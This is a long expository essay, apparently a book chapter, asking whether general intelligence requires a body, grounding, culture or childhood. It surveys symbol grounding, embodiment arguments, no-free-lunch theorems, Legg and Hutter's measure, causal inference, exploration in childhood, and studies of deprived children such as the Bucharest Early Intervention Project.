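A body can also help control its own movement. *Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of robotics by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier's view that an animal's movement comes partly from its shape, weight distribution and friction, and not only from central instructions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that real-world interaction is essential for getting from narrow to general AI. But they illustrate its value with a cleaning robot that learns where dirt collects, a navigation robot and a fire-rescue robot, all of which already have physical jobs.

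### Words defined by other words

The psychologist Stevan Harnad's argument depends much less on facts about humans. It builds on the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined following rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that his written replies looked like a native speaker's. He still would not understand Chinese, and he concluded that a computer following the same rules would not either.

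Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compares a symbol-processing program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. A person who already had a language might conceivably manage it. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts, but they had a first language and knowledge of the world to go on. Someone with no first language would only pass from one meaningless string to another. The argument is:

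1. A symbol-processing program manipulates its symbols only by their shape.
2. Defining symbols by means of other symbols never connects any of them with the things they stand for.
3. So the symbols mean something to the people who interpret them, but nothing to the program.
4. Symbols can have meaning for a system only if its own senses connect some of them with things.
5. So a system whose thoughts are about the world needs senses.

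Harnad also described how the connection might work. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the brain forms an analog copy of that shape. We can tell two horses apart by comparing such copies, but the copies vary endlessly and blend into one another, so recognising something as a horse also requires a detector for the features that distinguish horses from things we might confuse with them. Harnad thought a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections. The name "horse" would then attach to the detector's output. If "stripes" has a detector too, someone who is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes can recognise the first zebra she sees.

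Nothing in Harnad's argument is specific to human brains, so if it works, it applies to anything that thinks. But it would show only that thinking requires senses, not a whole body, since a fixed camera could supply the images. Harnad also allows that some of the detectors might be innate, and his scheme makes no use of hunger or any other need.

Searle's thought experiment is also a problem for anyone arguing that a computer needs a body. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) notes that Searle's conclusion covers the whole system, even with cameras and microphones added. If he is right, a robot would not understand Chinese either.

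Harnad's last step depends on the premise that meaning must come through the system's own senses. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) stays close to his position and treats text as ungrounded. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) suggests instead that meanings may be grounded in other symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that indefinitely many networks of symbols could be coherent, so coherence can't explain how we came to have one that suits our world. The names of towns and rivers in a careful fantasy novel, for example, fit together as well as those in an atlas, so the pattern alone doesn't show which book describes a real country. Something has to connect the symbols with the world, but it might not have to be the system's own senses.

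### The octopus and the text-trained model

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar objection to language models. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers each castaway itself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually fail, for instance when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways may never notice the switch. Intuitively, though, the octopus still seems to mean nothing by its messages.

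Experiments on what text-trained models know about the physical world can test the prediction about the catapult. But the claim that the octopus means nothing by its answers, however good they are, has to rest on a theory of meaning, because no answer would count against it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière first distinguish five things that people call grounding. A mental representation of a dog might connect with dogs themselves, with images and sounds of dogs in the same mind, with other words such as "pet", with what another speaker means by "dog", or with a store of facts about dogs. They argue that only the connection with dogs themselves, which they call referential grounding, solves Harnad's problem. The others connect one representation with another, without explaining how the second came to be about anything. Harnad's own solution has the same difficulty, since an image of a dog is also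 a representation, and someone still has to explain what makes it an image of a dog.

To show that rich sensory data would not be enough, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything millions of people perceive and do from birth. A network that learned to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would link the word "dog" with the sight, sound and feel of dogs. But it would learn only from records of other people's contact with the world, as a language model does. It would have much more information than a language model, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree.

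On their account, reference depends on causes and history. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it represents fire only for something that uses it as a sign. A representation must also be able to be wrong. Many philosophers explain how it can be wrong by saying that it has a function, acquired through selection or learning. Natural selection favoured certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

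Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models can meet these conditions without eyes or a body. The people who wrote the training text had interacted with the world, so the text's patterns carry information about it. Many models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If the judges prefer true answers, training can select internal states because they carry correct information. Adding a camera would not guarantee reference, since the system would still have to meet the same conditions.

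This is a good reply to the premise about the system's own senses, but it depends on what training selects, and judges may prefer answers that merely sound right. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but still considers the problem unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that the models understand anything. They have since observed that models have become more multimodal and more often work inside systems that use tools, so a model trained only on text is less typical than it was. It remains the important case here because it has the least contact with the world.

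Even if such a model refers to things, its ability to do so depends historically on people with bodies, who did the original perceiving. Humans borrow reference from other people too. None of us has seen Julius Caesar, but we can refer to him because our use of the name goes back through a chain of speakers to people who had. A model might borrow reference in the same way, but we already had other meaningful words when we first heard of Caesar, and whether the model had any is disputed.

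### Concepts built from bodily experience

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson started from the way people talk. Prices rise, arguments fall apart, and we grasp an idea or look back on a bad year. In *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999) they argued that such metaphors are systematic and that we think with them as well as talk with them. As an argument for the body, this becomes:

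1. People understand abstract matters through systematic metaphors from bodily experience.
2. These metaphors supply much of the structure with which people reason about abstract matters.
3. A mind that never had a body would lack that experience, and nothing else could supply the structure.
4. So a mind that never had a body could not have abstract concepts like ours or any that did the same work.

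Everyday speech is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because people can keep using an expression after they stop thinking of the image behind it. Few people picture a hand when they say they grasp a theorem. Lakoff and Johnson could reply that the metaphor works unconsciously, but that would make their claim harder to test. Mitchell cites other evidence, including research suggesting that the brain systems for thinking are richly connected to those for sensing and moving, and that abstract thought uses neural "maps" based on the body.

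If Lakoff and Johnson are right, humans need bodily experience to develop abstract thought, though people born without limbs or sight may show that a child can do without much of it. Bodily experience may also have been necessary historically, because speakers with bodies created the metaphors in our languages. Bakshi cites the 1999 book to support the claim that any general intelligence requires grounding, but the book's evidence is only about humans.

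The argument also depends on the claim that only bodily experience could supply the structure, which is doubtful. For example, the metaphor that more is up comes naturally to anyone who has watched water rise in a glass. It helps us think about quantities because heights, like quantities, have an order. Positions in a list also have an order, and would serve just as well for comparing two prices. A mind that started from lists might find it odd to say that prices rise, but still understand economics as well as we do.

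### Life and self-maintenance

Another argument starts from the fact that living things can die. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described an organism as a system that continually produces its own parts, and held that living is a process of cognition. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that reasoning depends on homeostasis, the regulation that keeps conditions in the body within safe limits. On his account, bodily feelings mark some options as good or bad before we weigh them. He described patients with damage to the front of the brain who still did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions in their own lives.

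Together these views suggest that thinking requires caring how things turn out, that only something that must keep itself going can care, and that such a thing must have a body to maintain. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) makes a related point about Harnad's problem. A robot's sensors can causally link the word "tree" to a tree. But "tree" means different things to a forester and a genealogist, and that link alone does not give the robot a meaning that is independent of human interpreters.

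Damasio's patients are evidence about the human brain, so they can show at most what humans need. Maturana and Varela's claim that living is cognition would make the need universal, but almost by definition. It implies that a bacterium has cognition whether or not it can learn any new task. Connecting life with general intelligence requires the further claim that only a self-maintaining thing can have goals that guide learning across a wide range of tasks.

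Ma and Narayanan reject this addition. They regard survival as one difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and think that a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment could take its place. A critic might answer that the goal would be the programmer's and not the machine's. That may matter a great deal to whether the machine cares about anything, but it is less clear why it should limit what the machine can learn to do.

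A more general reply is multiple realizability, the idea that different materials can perform the same function. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the example of money: strings of beads, banknotes and signed cheques have very little physical in common, yet people can pay with any of them. If thinking is like paying, both living tissue and a computer chip might be able to do it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the material itself matters, but it is incomplete as a reply to the arguments for a body, because a mind might still need whatever the body does, even if another material could do it. To show that a mind can do without a body, one has to identify what the body does and find a functional substitute for it.

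Beaulieu and Kriegman accept much of the argument from life but do not tie it to having a body. They call ordinary robots "glamour muscles" because these robots copy the outward form of living things while people design and maintain them. A phone can warn its owner that the battery is low, but running out has no lasting effect on the phone, which works just as well once someone plugs it in. For them, embodiment means taking part in one's own construction and upkeep, at the risk of breaking down. They infer that a program unable to move through space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

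One of Beaulieu and Kriegman's examples is a device the cyberneticist Gordon Pask made in the 1950s. Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied energy for growth only where a circuit's output responded to sound. The device developed a kind of ear, though nobody had designed one. An ordinary robot's light sensor, by contrast, will never turn into a smoke detector. Pask's device shows that a machine can acquire a sense its maker did not build in, but he still chose which sense to reward. Beaulieu and Kriegman expect machines like this to be more flexible, but they do not show that a system with fixed sensors and outputs could never learn a wide range of skills.

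### Whether it depends on the surroundings

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who builds machines that learn somewhat as infants do, doubts that there is a general answer to whether thinking requires a body. In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), he argues that each kind of intelligence suits the problems of a particular environment. Ants cope with extreme climates and chemical conditions that humans handle badly, so by an ant's standards humans are not very intelligent. For a creature that lives in the physical world, controlling its body is one of the problems, and the body has evolved in ways that make that problem easier. Oudeyer suggests that there may be entities in other environments whose problems have less to do with physics and for which a body matters less.

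He expects a system without a humanlike body to have great difficulty understanding language as humans do, because many meanings relate what our bodies can do to the effects on our surroundings. He does not argue that every intelligence needs a body.

Oudeyer also rejects the idea of general intelligence, and that part of his view is harder to apply here. A system with a wide range of skills would probably face some physical problems, and would then need a way to act on physical things. This is a much weaker requirement than needing a body to think, because the system might borrow a robot for an afternoon or ask a person to help.

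### Ma and Narayanan's argument

Ma and Narayanan try to settle the matter by defining intelligence and checking whether each part of it requires a body. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Grounding, for them, means giving symbols consistent values that depend on things outside the symbols. They take five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and propose four properties that would together satisfy all of them:

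- **Motivation.** An agent must prefer some states to others. Symbols alone do not rank anything as better or worse, so motivation requires grounding, but a digital environment can provide it.
- **Prediction.** This requires neither grounding nor a body, since a language model can predict text from statistical patterns alone.
- **Understanding causality.** An agent must act and see what changes. The environment has to respond consistently, but it can consist of files and websites.
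- **Learning from experience.** An agent must be able to tell good outcomes from bad, which again requires grounding, and must have a way to improve. Game-playing programs improve by trial and error without a body.

They conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment.

Ma and Narayanan argue that the four properties are enough for intelligence, and that three of them require grounding. It does not follow that intelligence requires grounding, because something might be intelligent without having those three properties. They add that prediction alone would not satisfy any of the five definitions, but this rules out only one alternative.

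Their argument about the body is better constructed. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and something without a body could have all four, then intelligence does not require a body. But they mostly consider the properties one at a time, and something without a body might be able to have each of them but not all four together. The list also leaves out breadth. A program that learns Go arguably has all four properties within Go, since it has a goal, predicts how a game will develop, responds to the effects of its moves and improves with experience, but it can do nothing else.

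In a broader example, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that roams the internet, writes its own tools and tries to earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It sells code and data processing, compares the returns and expands whatever pays best. A cooperative human sets its goals, transfers money for it and gets it past tests designed to keep bots out. Ma and Narayanan argue that such an agent, "if implemented optimally", could match that human on arbitrarily complex tasks. But defenders of embodiment doubt that anyone could implement it, and the agent still relies on a human who has a body.

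Some people object that a computer already has a body, and Ma and Narayanan reply that the same computation gives the same result on different hardware. This will not persuade anyone who denies that thinking is computation. They credit Dreyfus with the objection that the world contains more information than symbols can convey, and reply with the theorem that regular samples taken at twice a continuous signal's highest frequency can reproduce it without loss. But Dreyfus was also concerned with relevance, which the theorem does not address. A perfect recording of a kitchen does not show which parts of it matter to a hungry person. Finally, Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, and that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems. They deny only that intelligence requires physical intuition.

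Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. The definition of embodiment matters most. The imagined internet agent would be an intelligence without a body under their definition, but an embodied one under the looser definition in the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues, which includes virtual systems. The two classifications would differ even if everyone agreed about what the agent could do.

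## What mathematics says any learner needs

Most of the arguments about the body depended on facts about humans or on a disputed definition. Theorems about learning don't rely on such facts, because they apply to any procedure that draws conclusions from data, whatever carries it out. But people have often claimed that these theorems show more than they do.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all learning algorithms do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, summarises them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

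*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with a person who gets a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and predicts, from the previous days alone, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). Eight histories are possible. The table compares two rules that both guess T on the first day. After that, one rule guesses that today's oatmeal will be like yesterday's, and the other that it will be the opposite.

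| History | Mistakes by "same as yesterday" | Mistakes by "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each rule makes 12 mistakes in 24 predictions. It gets every prediction right in one history and every prediction wrong in another. It makes one mistake in three of the other histories and two mistakes in the remaining three. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the same holds for all 128 possible rules, including the one that always guesses T. After any two mornings, two histories are still possible. The third bowl is tasty in only one of them, so any guess about it is right in exactly one.

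The general proof works the same way. Suppose each of n points has one of k labels, and a learner that considers every labelling equally likely has seen m of the points. Then k^(n−m) labellings remain possible. As *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains, these divide equally among the k possible labels of any unseen point, so the learner gives each label a probability of 1/k, however many other points it has seen.

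### Whether the theorem rules out general intelligence

In his 2017 essay, Chollet cited the theorem as proof that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He reasoned that if no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, intelligence only makes sense in relation to a specific problem. In his view, human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus.

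In *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial because it shows only that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem. He thought it a bad sign that anyone would use it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI. Yudkowsky, in the reply for MIRI, illustrated the same objection with coin flips. Someone who considers every sequence of flips equally likely could see a thousand heads in a row and still give the next flip a 50% chance of being tails. If that assumption were right, nobody could learn anything, but it is wrong about the world we live in.

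Yudkowsky also argued that some predictors are more general than others in a world with patterns. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works only for coins that land heads about that often, while Laplace's rule of succession can learn the frequency of any coin. A person can also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would just give heads a chance of about one in three on every flip. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that favours sequences that short programs can produce, would eventually find any pattern with a short enough program, though nobody could carry it out. Even in a random world, these more general predictors need not do much worse than guessing.

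This is a good answer to Chollet. General intelligence, as defined here, covers a very wide range of tasks, while the theorem is about an average over all possible tasks, most of which have no pattern to find. So the theorem can't show how wide the human range is.

Wolpert has a fair complaint about such replies. He assumed that all problems are equally likely as a tool for comparing algorithms, and never claimed it was true. He also points out that showing some problems are more likely than others doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. His example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tests several methods on data not used to train them and picks the most accurate. Another scientist could pick the least accurate. Over all possible problems, the second scientist does better as often as the first, so preferring the first one's approach requires an assumption about which problems actually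 come up.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Assuming a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and they see no reason why anyone who rejects it should first prove that some other distribution is correct. They accept the weaker result that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds in every situation where some other such algorithm would.

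There is some evidence that real-world data is simpler than random data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured the simplicity of data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Random data almost never has a short program: at most one random string in 1,024 has a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string itself. But Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels in most of the real datasets they tried. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks, into images and fed them to neural networks built for vision. The networks still generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure. Language models gave higher probability to simple sequences of numbers even before any training.

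These results suggest that one learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many unrelated subjects. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) had argued this on theoretical grounds in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. The results don't refute Wolpert, who regards a preference for simplicity as one more assumption about the world. The datasets may also be a biased sample, since researchers tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern.

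Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that brains are approximate Turing machines, which can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a real brain, with limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each.

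Both sides are partly right. Turing machines describe what can be computed with unlimited time and memory, so they are a poor guide to what a person can learn in a lifetime. But the energy argument depends on each task needing its own share of energy, and some learning helps with many tasks. Learning to read, for example, helps with thousands. A tiny fraction of all possible problems could also include most of the problems anyone will ever have.

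### Assumptions and the limit on efficiency

Both sides also accept that a learner can't generalise from data without assumptions. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's second breakfast example, a bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways of dividing them into tasty and not tasty. Someone who assumes nothing can try seven kinds and still not know whether the eighth is tasty.

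Now suppose she assumes that at most one feature matters. Only eight of the 256 possibilities remain, because either every bowl is tasty, or none is, or one of the three features decides it in one direction or the other. She can then find the answer with three bowls:

- a cold, dull one that doesn't smell
- a hot, bright one that doesn't smell
- a hot, dull one that reeks

If she likes the first two and dislikes the third, the smell must be the cause, and she can predict whether she will like the five kinds she has never tried. The assumption could also mislead her. If the only bad bowls are those that are both hot and dull, she will get the same three results and wrongly conclude that the smell is the cause.

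An assumption can come from evolution or an engineer, but it can also come with the particular problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald emphasise that many standard algorithms take a set of candidate explanations as a separate input, so the same algorithm can work with different assumptions in different subjects. A teacher who tells a pupil "it's probably only one thing" supplies an assumption in a similar way. Culture can therefore supply assumptions as well as facts, but the theorem gives no reason to think that only culture can.

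The example also has a limit on efficiency, since even the cleverest learner needs three yes-or-no answers to distinguish eight equally likely possibilities. Chollet has since made a similar claim about intelligence in general. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is between a learner's experience and the general understanding it forms from that experience. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further improvement eventually hardly matters. Towell, a blogger who disagrees with him, takes him to mean that humans are already close to that point.

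Such a bound plausibly exists, but it depends on the learner's assumptions. Someone who already knew that only smell mattered, and just had to find out whether a smell was good or bad, would need one bowl instead of three. The existence of a bound also wouldn't show that humans are near it. Towell argues that we are efficient at the kinds of problem our ancestors faced and much worse at problems where hundreds of variables interact, because we can keep only about seven things in mind at once. His main example is AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is rather weak evidence about efficiency, since it learned from a large collection of structures that scientists had already worked out, but it does show that a machine can outperform us without learning more from each example. A learner no more efficient than we are could therefore still achieve more than we do,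 by having far more experience or going through it much faster.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper, "Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence", includes an assumption about the world in its measure of intelligence. They imagine an agent that repeatedly takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward from its environment. The agent's intelligence is

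Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. The terms are:

- **π** is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses actions.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
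- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- **Υ(π)**, the sum, is the agent's score.

Full reward in one environment with a 10-bit program counts as much as full reward in 1,024 environments with 20-bit programs. Because these weights favour environments with simple patterns, the no-free-lunch theorem does not make all agents equal.

The formula has no term for a body, a culture or a childhood. An agent needs only some way to act, observe and receive rewards, and a text connection would be enough. This might look like a proof that intelligence needs none of the three, especially as Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, AIXI. It considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

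But nobody can build AIXI. It would have to know which of infinitely many programs ever produce an output, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible for a related reason: no finite system could do well in such a vast range of environments. This seems too harsh, because agents can have more or less intelligence even if none can reach the maximum. But the objection is a good reason not to treat AIXI as evidence about what finite learners can do without.

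AIXI doesn't need a culture, partly because it has unlimited computing power. Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two large primes multiply to a given number, but finding them from the product can take years. People who inherit solutions from earlier generations can skip the search, but this wouldn't help AIXI, which can search through everything itself. AIXI also doesn't have to protect itself, because Hutter's mathematics places the agent outside its environment, where nothing can damage the process that chooses its actions. A finite machine would have limited computing power for its searches and might break down.

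Even AIXI depends on its starting assumptions. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI behave very badly.

### Telling cause from effect

A learner may be unable to identify causes just by watching. Suppose a lamp and a fan are each on half the time, and they are both on or both off 82% of the time. This has at least three possible explanations. The lamp might control the fan, with the fan matching it 82% of the time. The fan might control the lamp in the same way. Or a hidden timer might control both, with each matching the timer 90% of the time independently of the other. They would then agree when both match the timer (81%) or both fail to (1%), which again makes 82%.

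All three explanations predict the same observations, but they differ on what will happen if someone turns on one of the devices.

| Explanation | Fan is on, when the lamp happens to be on | Fan is on, when someone turns the lamp on | Lamp is on, when someone turns the fan on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp controls the fan | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| The fan controls the lamp | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| A timer controls both | 82% | 50% | 50% |

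An intervention works because it disconnects a device from whatever normally controls it. If an intervention turned the lamp on, the lamp no longer carries any information about the timer, or about the fan. Observation reveals the probability in the first column of figures, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as P(fan | lamp), but not the one in the second, which he writes as P(fan | do(lamp)).

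Extra assumptions can sometimes replace an intervention. If the lamp always comes on a second before the fan, and causes come before their effects, then the fan isn't turning on the lamp, though a timer might still control both. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that the shape of the data can reveal which of two measured quantities causes the other. Their method assumes that the effect is proportional to the cause plus some independent noise, that no hidden factor influences both, and that the quantities don't follow a bell curve. The data alone can't guarantee that all these assumptions hold.

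The learner doesn't have to be the one who intervenes. If someone else turns the lamp on and off according to coin tosses and writes down what the fan does, anyone who reads the notes can rule out the same explanations. The reader has to know that the coin decided, because a list of when the lamp and fan were on would again fit all three possibilities. Medical students learn from drug trials this way without running any. A learner without a body could read the results too, but could learn only from experiments that others had thought to run. To answer a new question, it would need new interventions, assumptions that settle the matter, or someone to ask.

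### Childhood as exploration

Interventions take time that a learner could spend on things it already knows how to do. In "Childhood as a Solution to Explore–Exploit Tensions" (2020), the psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that a long childhood evolved as a way of dealing with this trade-off. Children can try things out because adults feed and protect them, and they use what they have learned when they grow up. She compares this to simulated annealing, a search method in which a computer starts with large random jumps between possible solutions and gradually moves to small improvements.

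A game with two levers shows why exploration should come early. The first lever always gives 5 points. The second gives either 10 points every time or nothing every time, and the player thinks there is a 40% chance that it gives 10. With one turn left, she should pull the first lever, because the second is worth only 4 points on average. With ten turns left, she should try the second. If it gives 10, she can keep pulling it and score 100. If it gives nothing, she can go back to the first lever and score 45. Her average score is 67, compared with 50 if she never tries the second lever. If she waits until the fifth turn to try it, the average falls to 59, because she has less time to use what she learns.

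Protection matters if mistakes are permanent. Suppose the second lever also ends the game if it pays nothing. Trying it at the start is now worth only 40 on average, so she should never pull it. A parent who could keep the game going after a bad pull would raise the value back to 67.

Some evidence suggests that children explore more than adults. In a 2014 study by Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues, preschoolers and adults had to work out which objects made a machine light up. After seeing examples in which two objects had to be on the machine together, the children were quicker than the adults to conclude that new objects worked the same way. Emily Liquin and Gopnik reported in 2022 that children explored more than adults in a game where exploring could mean losing rewards, and that they learned the game's real rules better. These studies support Gopnik's account of what human childhood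 is for, but they can't show whether other learners need a childhood.

The argument shows only that a learner needs some exploration. Exploring early is better if the world stays much the same, but if the levers changed their payments every few turns, a player who stopped exploring after childhood would do badly. A learner needs a protected period only if exploring is worthwhile and mistakes would otherwise be too harmful. A program that can go back to a saved copy is protected for as long as it runs, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself, could lose any number of games without harm. It is harder to protect a robot that can fall down the stairs, or to arrange such protection for a program whose mistakes affect other people.

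### Functions and the means that supply them

These results imply that a learner needs information about its surroundings and, unless its assumptions already settle the matter, feedback that distinguishes better answers from worse ones. In prediction, the next observation can provide that feedback. If the available data leave a question open, someone has to explore, though not necessarily the learner. The learner also needs prior assumptions whenever it has to go beyond what it has seen. The last column of the table lists possible functional substitutes, but whether they could supply enough for general intelligence is a separate question.

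| Function | Why a learner needs it | What supplies it to humans | What else might supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Assumptions alone don't show which of the possible worlds is the actual one | The senses, and what other people say and write | Recorded data, instruments, a simulated environment |
| Feedback | Without it, a learner can't tell which of its guesses or actions were better | Pleasure and pain, the results of actions, correction by others | A programmed goal, a score, prediction errors |
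| Exploration | Passive observation can leave several explanations equally good | Movement and play, with adults to limit the damage, and other people's experiments | Commands to a device, trials in simulation, records of interventions |
| Prior assumptions | Data leave unseen cases open | Evolution, earlier learning, teaching | An engineer's design, earlier training, a preference for simple explanations |

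## People who grew up without language, care, sight or limbs

Children usually get information, correction and chances to explore from several sources at once, including their senses, their limbs and the people around them. Some people grow up without one of these sources. Researchers can't ethically deprive a child of one, so most of what they know comes from accidents of birth, illness and crime, where one loss tends to bring others. In Romania, however, they were able to run a proper experiment by restoring care to children who had already lost it.

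### Victor and Genie

In 1800 a boy of about twelve who could not speak came out of the woods in Aveyron, in southern France. Jean Marc Gaspard Itard, a physician in Paris, named him Victor and spent about five years trying to educate him. Victor learned to fetch things when Itard showed him their written names, but he never spoke more than a few words.

Nobody knows what Victor of Aveyron was like before he went into the woods. Philippe Pinel, the best-known French psychiatrist of the time, examined him and thought the boy had a lifelong mental disability. Some later writers have suspected autism. If his parents abandoned him because he was not developing normally, his condition would have led to his isolation rather than resulted from it.

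In 1970 the authorities in California found a thirteen-year-old girl whom researchers called Genie. Her father had kept her shut in a bedroom since she was about twenty months old, strapped her to a potty chair for much of the day and beaten her when she made a noise. She was severely undernourished. The linguist Susan Curtiss, who worked with her for several years, reported that Genie learned many words and joined them into short phrases but never mastered English grammar. She did much better on some tests that needed no words, such as recognising an object from an incomplete picture. A doctor had suspected a disability when she was a baby. Curtiss doubted it, because Genie's scores for mental age kept rising after her rescue, but other researchers disagreed.

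Hunger, beatings and confinement could each have harmed Genie's brain or made her afraid to speak, so her case can't show what a lack of language does by itself. The two cases are at most a hint that isolation affects some abilities more than others. Genie had more trouble with grammar than with pictures, and Victor had apparently kept himself alive in the woods through more than one winter.

### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

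Research on orphanages has the same problem that Pinel raised about Victor. Adoptive families may choose the healthier or livelier children, so those who stay behind may do worse for reasons unrelated to the orphanage. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began around 2000, avoided this by choosing at random which children went to families. Romania had tens of thousands of children in institutions at the time. In such institutions, each staff member typically looked after many children on a rigid timetable, and the children got little conversation or individual attention.

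*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) describes how the trial worked. The researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, such as genetic syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. The other 136 were between five months and two years eight months old. The researchers drew slips with the children's identification numbers from a hat to assign half to foster families and half to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. Foster care hardly existed in Bucharest, so the researchers recruited 56 families themselves, provided social workers to support them and encouraged them to commit emotionally to the child.

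The researchers left later decisions about where the children lived to the Romanian authorities and kept no child in an institution for the sake of the study. By the age of 18, all but 13 of the care-as-usual group had moved to a family. The analysis still groups the children by their original random assignment, which keeps the comparison fair. But the comparison is then between an early move to a good foster home and a later move to some family or, for a few, no move at all, so the results probably understate the effects of a whole childhood in an institution.

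*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports the most recent IQ scores, taken at age 18 from 95 of the original children and 40 others from Bucharest who had never lived in an institution. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two people in three score between 85 and 115. The table gives each group's average at 18 and at two earlier ages.

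| Group | 3½ years | 4½ years | 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care as usual | 77 | 73 | 65 |
| Foster care | 86 | 81 | 73 |
| Never in an institution | 103 | 109 | 95 |

The researchers used different tests at different ages, so the falling scores from left to right do not show that anyone's abilities declined. It is more useful to compare the groups at the same age. At 18, the foster-care group scored about nine points higher than the care-as-usual group. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in forty if foster care had no effect. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis* found that the benefit for IQ had stayed about the same size since early childhood, although gains from programmes for young children often fade.

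The foster-care group still scored about 21 points lower than the children who had never lived in an institution. Humphreys and colleagues take this to mean that even a good foster home did not fully undo the earlier deprivation. They may be right, but chance did not decide who entered an institution in the first place. The abandoned children had weighed less at birth, and their mothers may have had worse food or medical care in pregnancy. The nine-point difference is therefore much better evidence about the effect of care than the 21-point difference.

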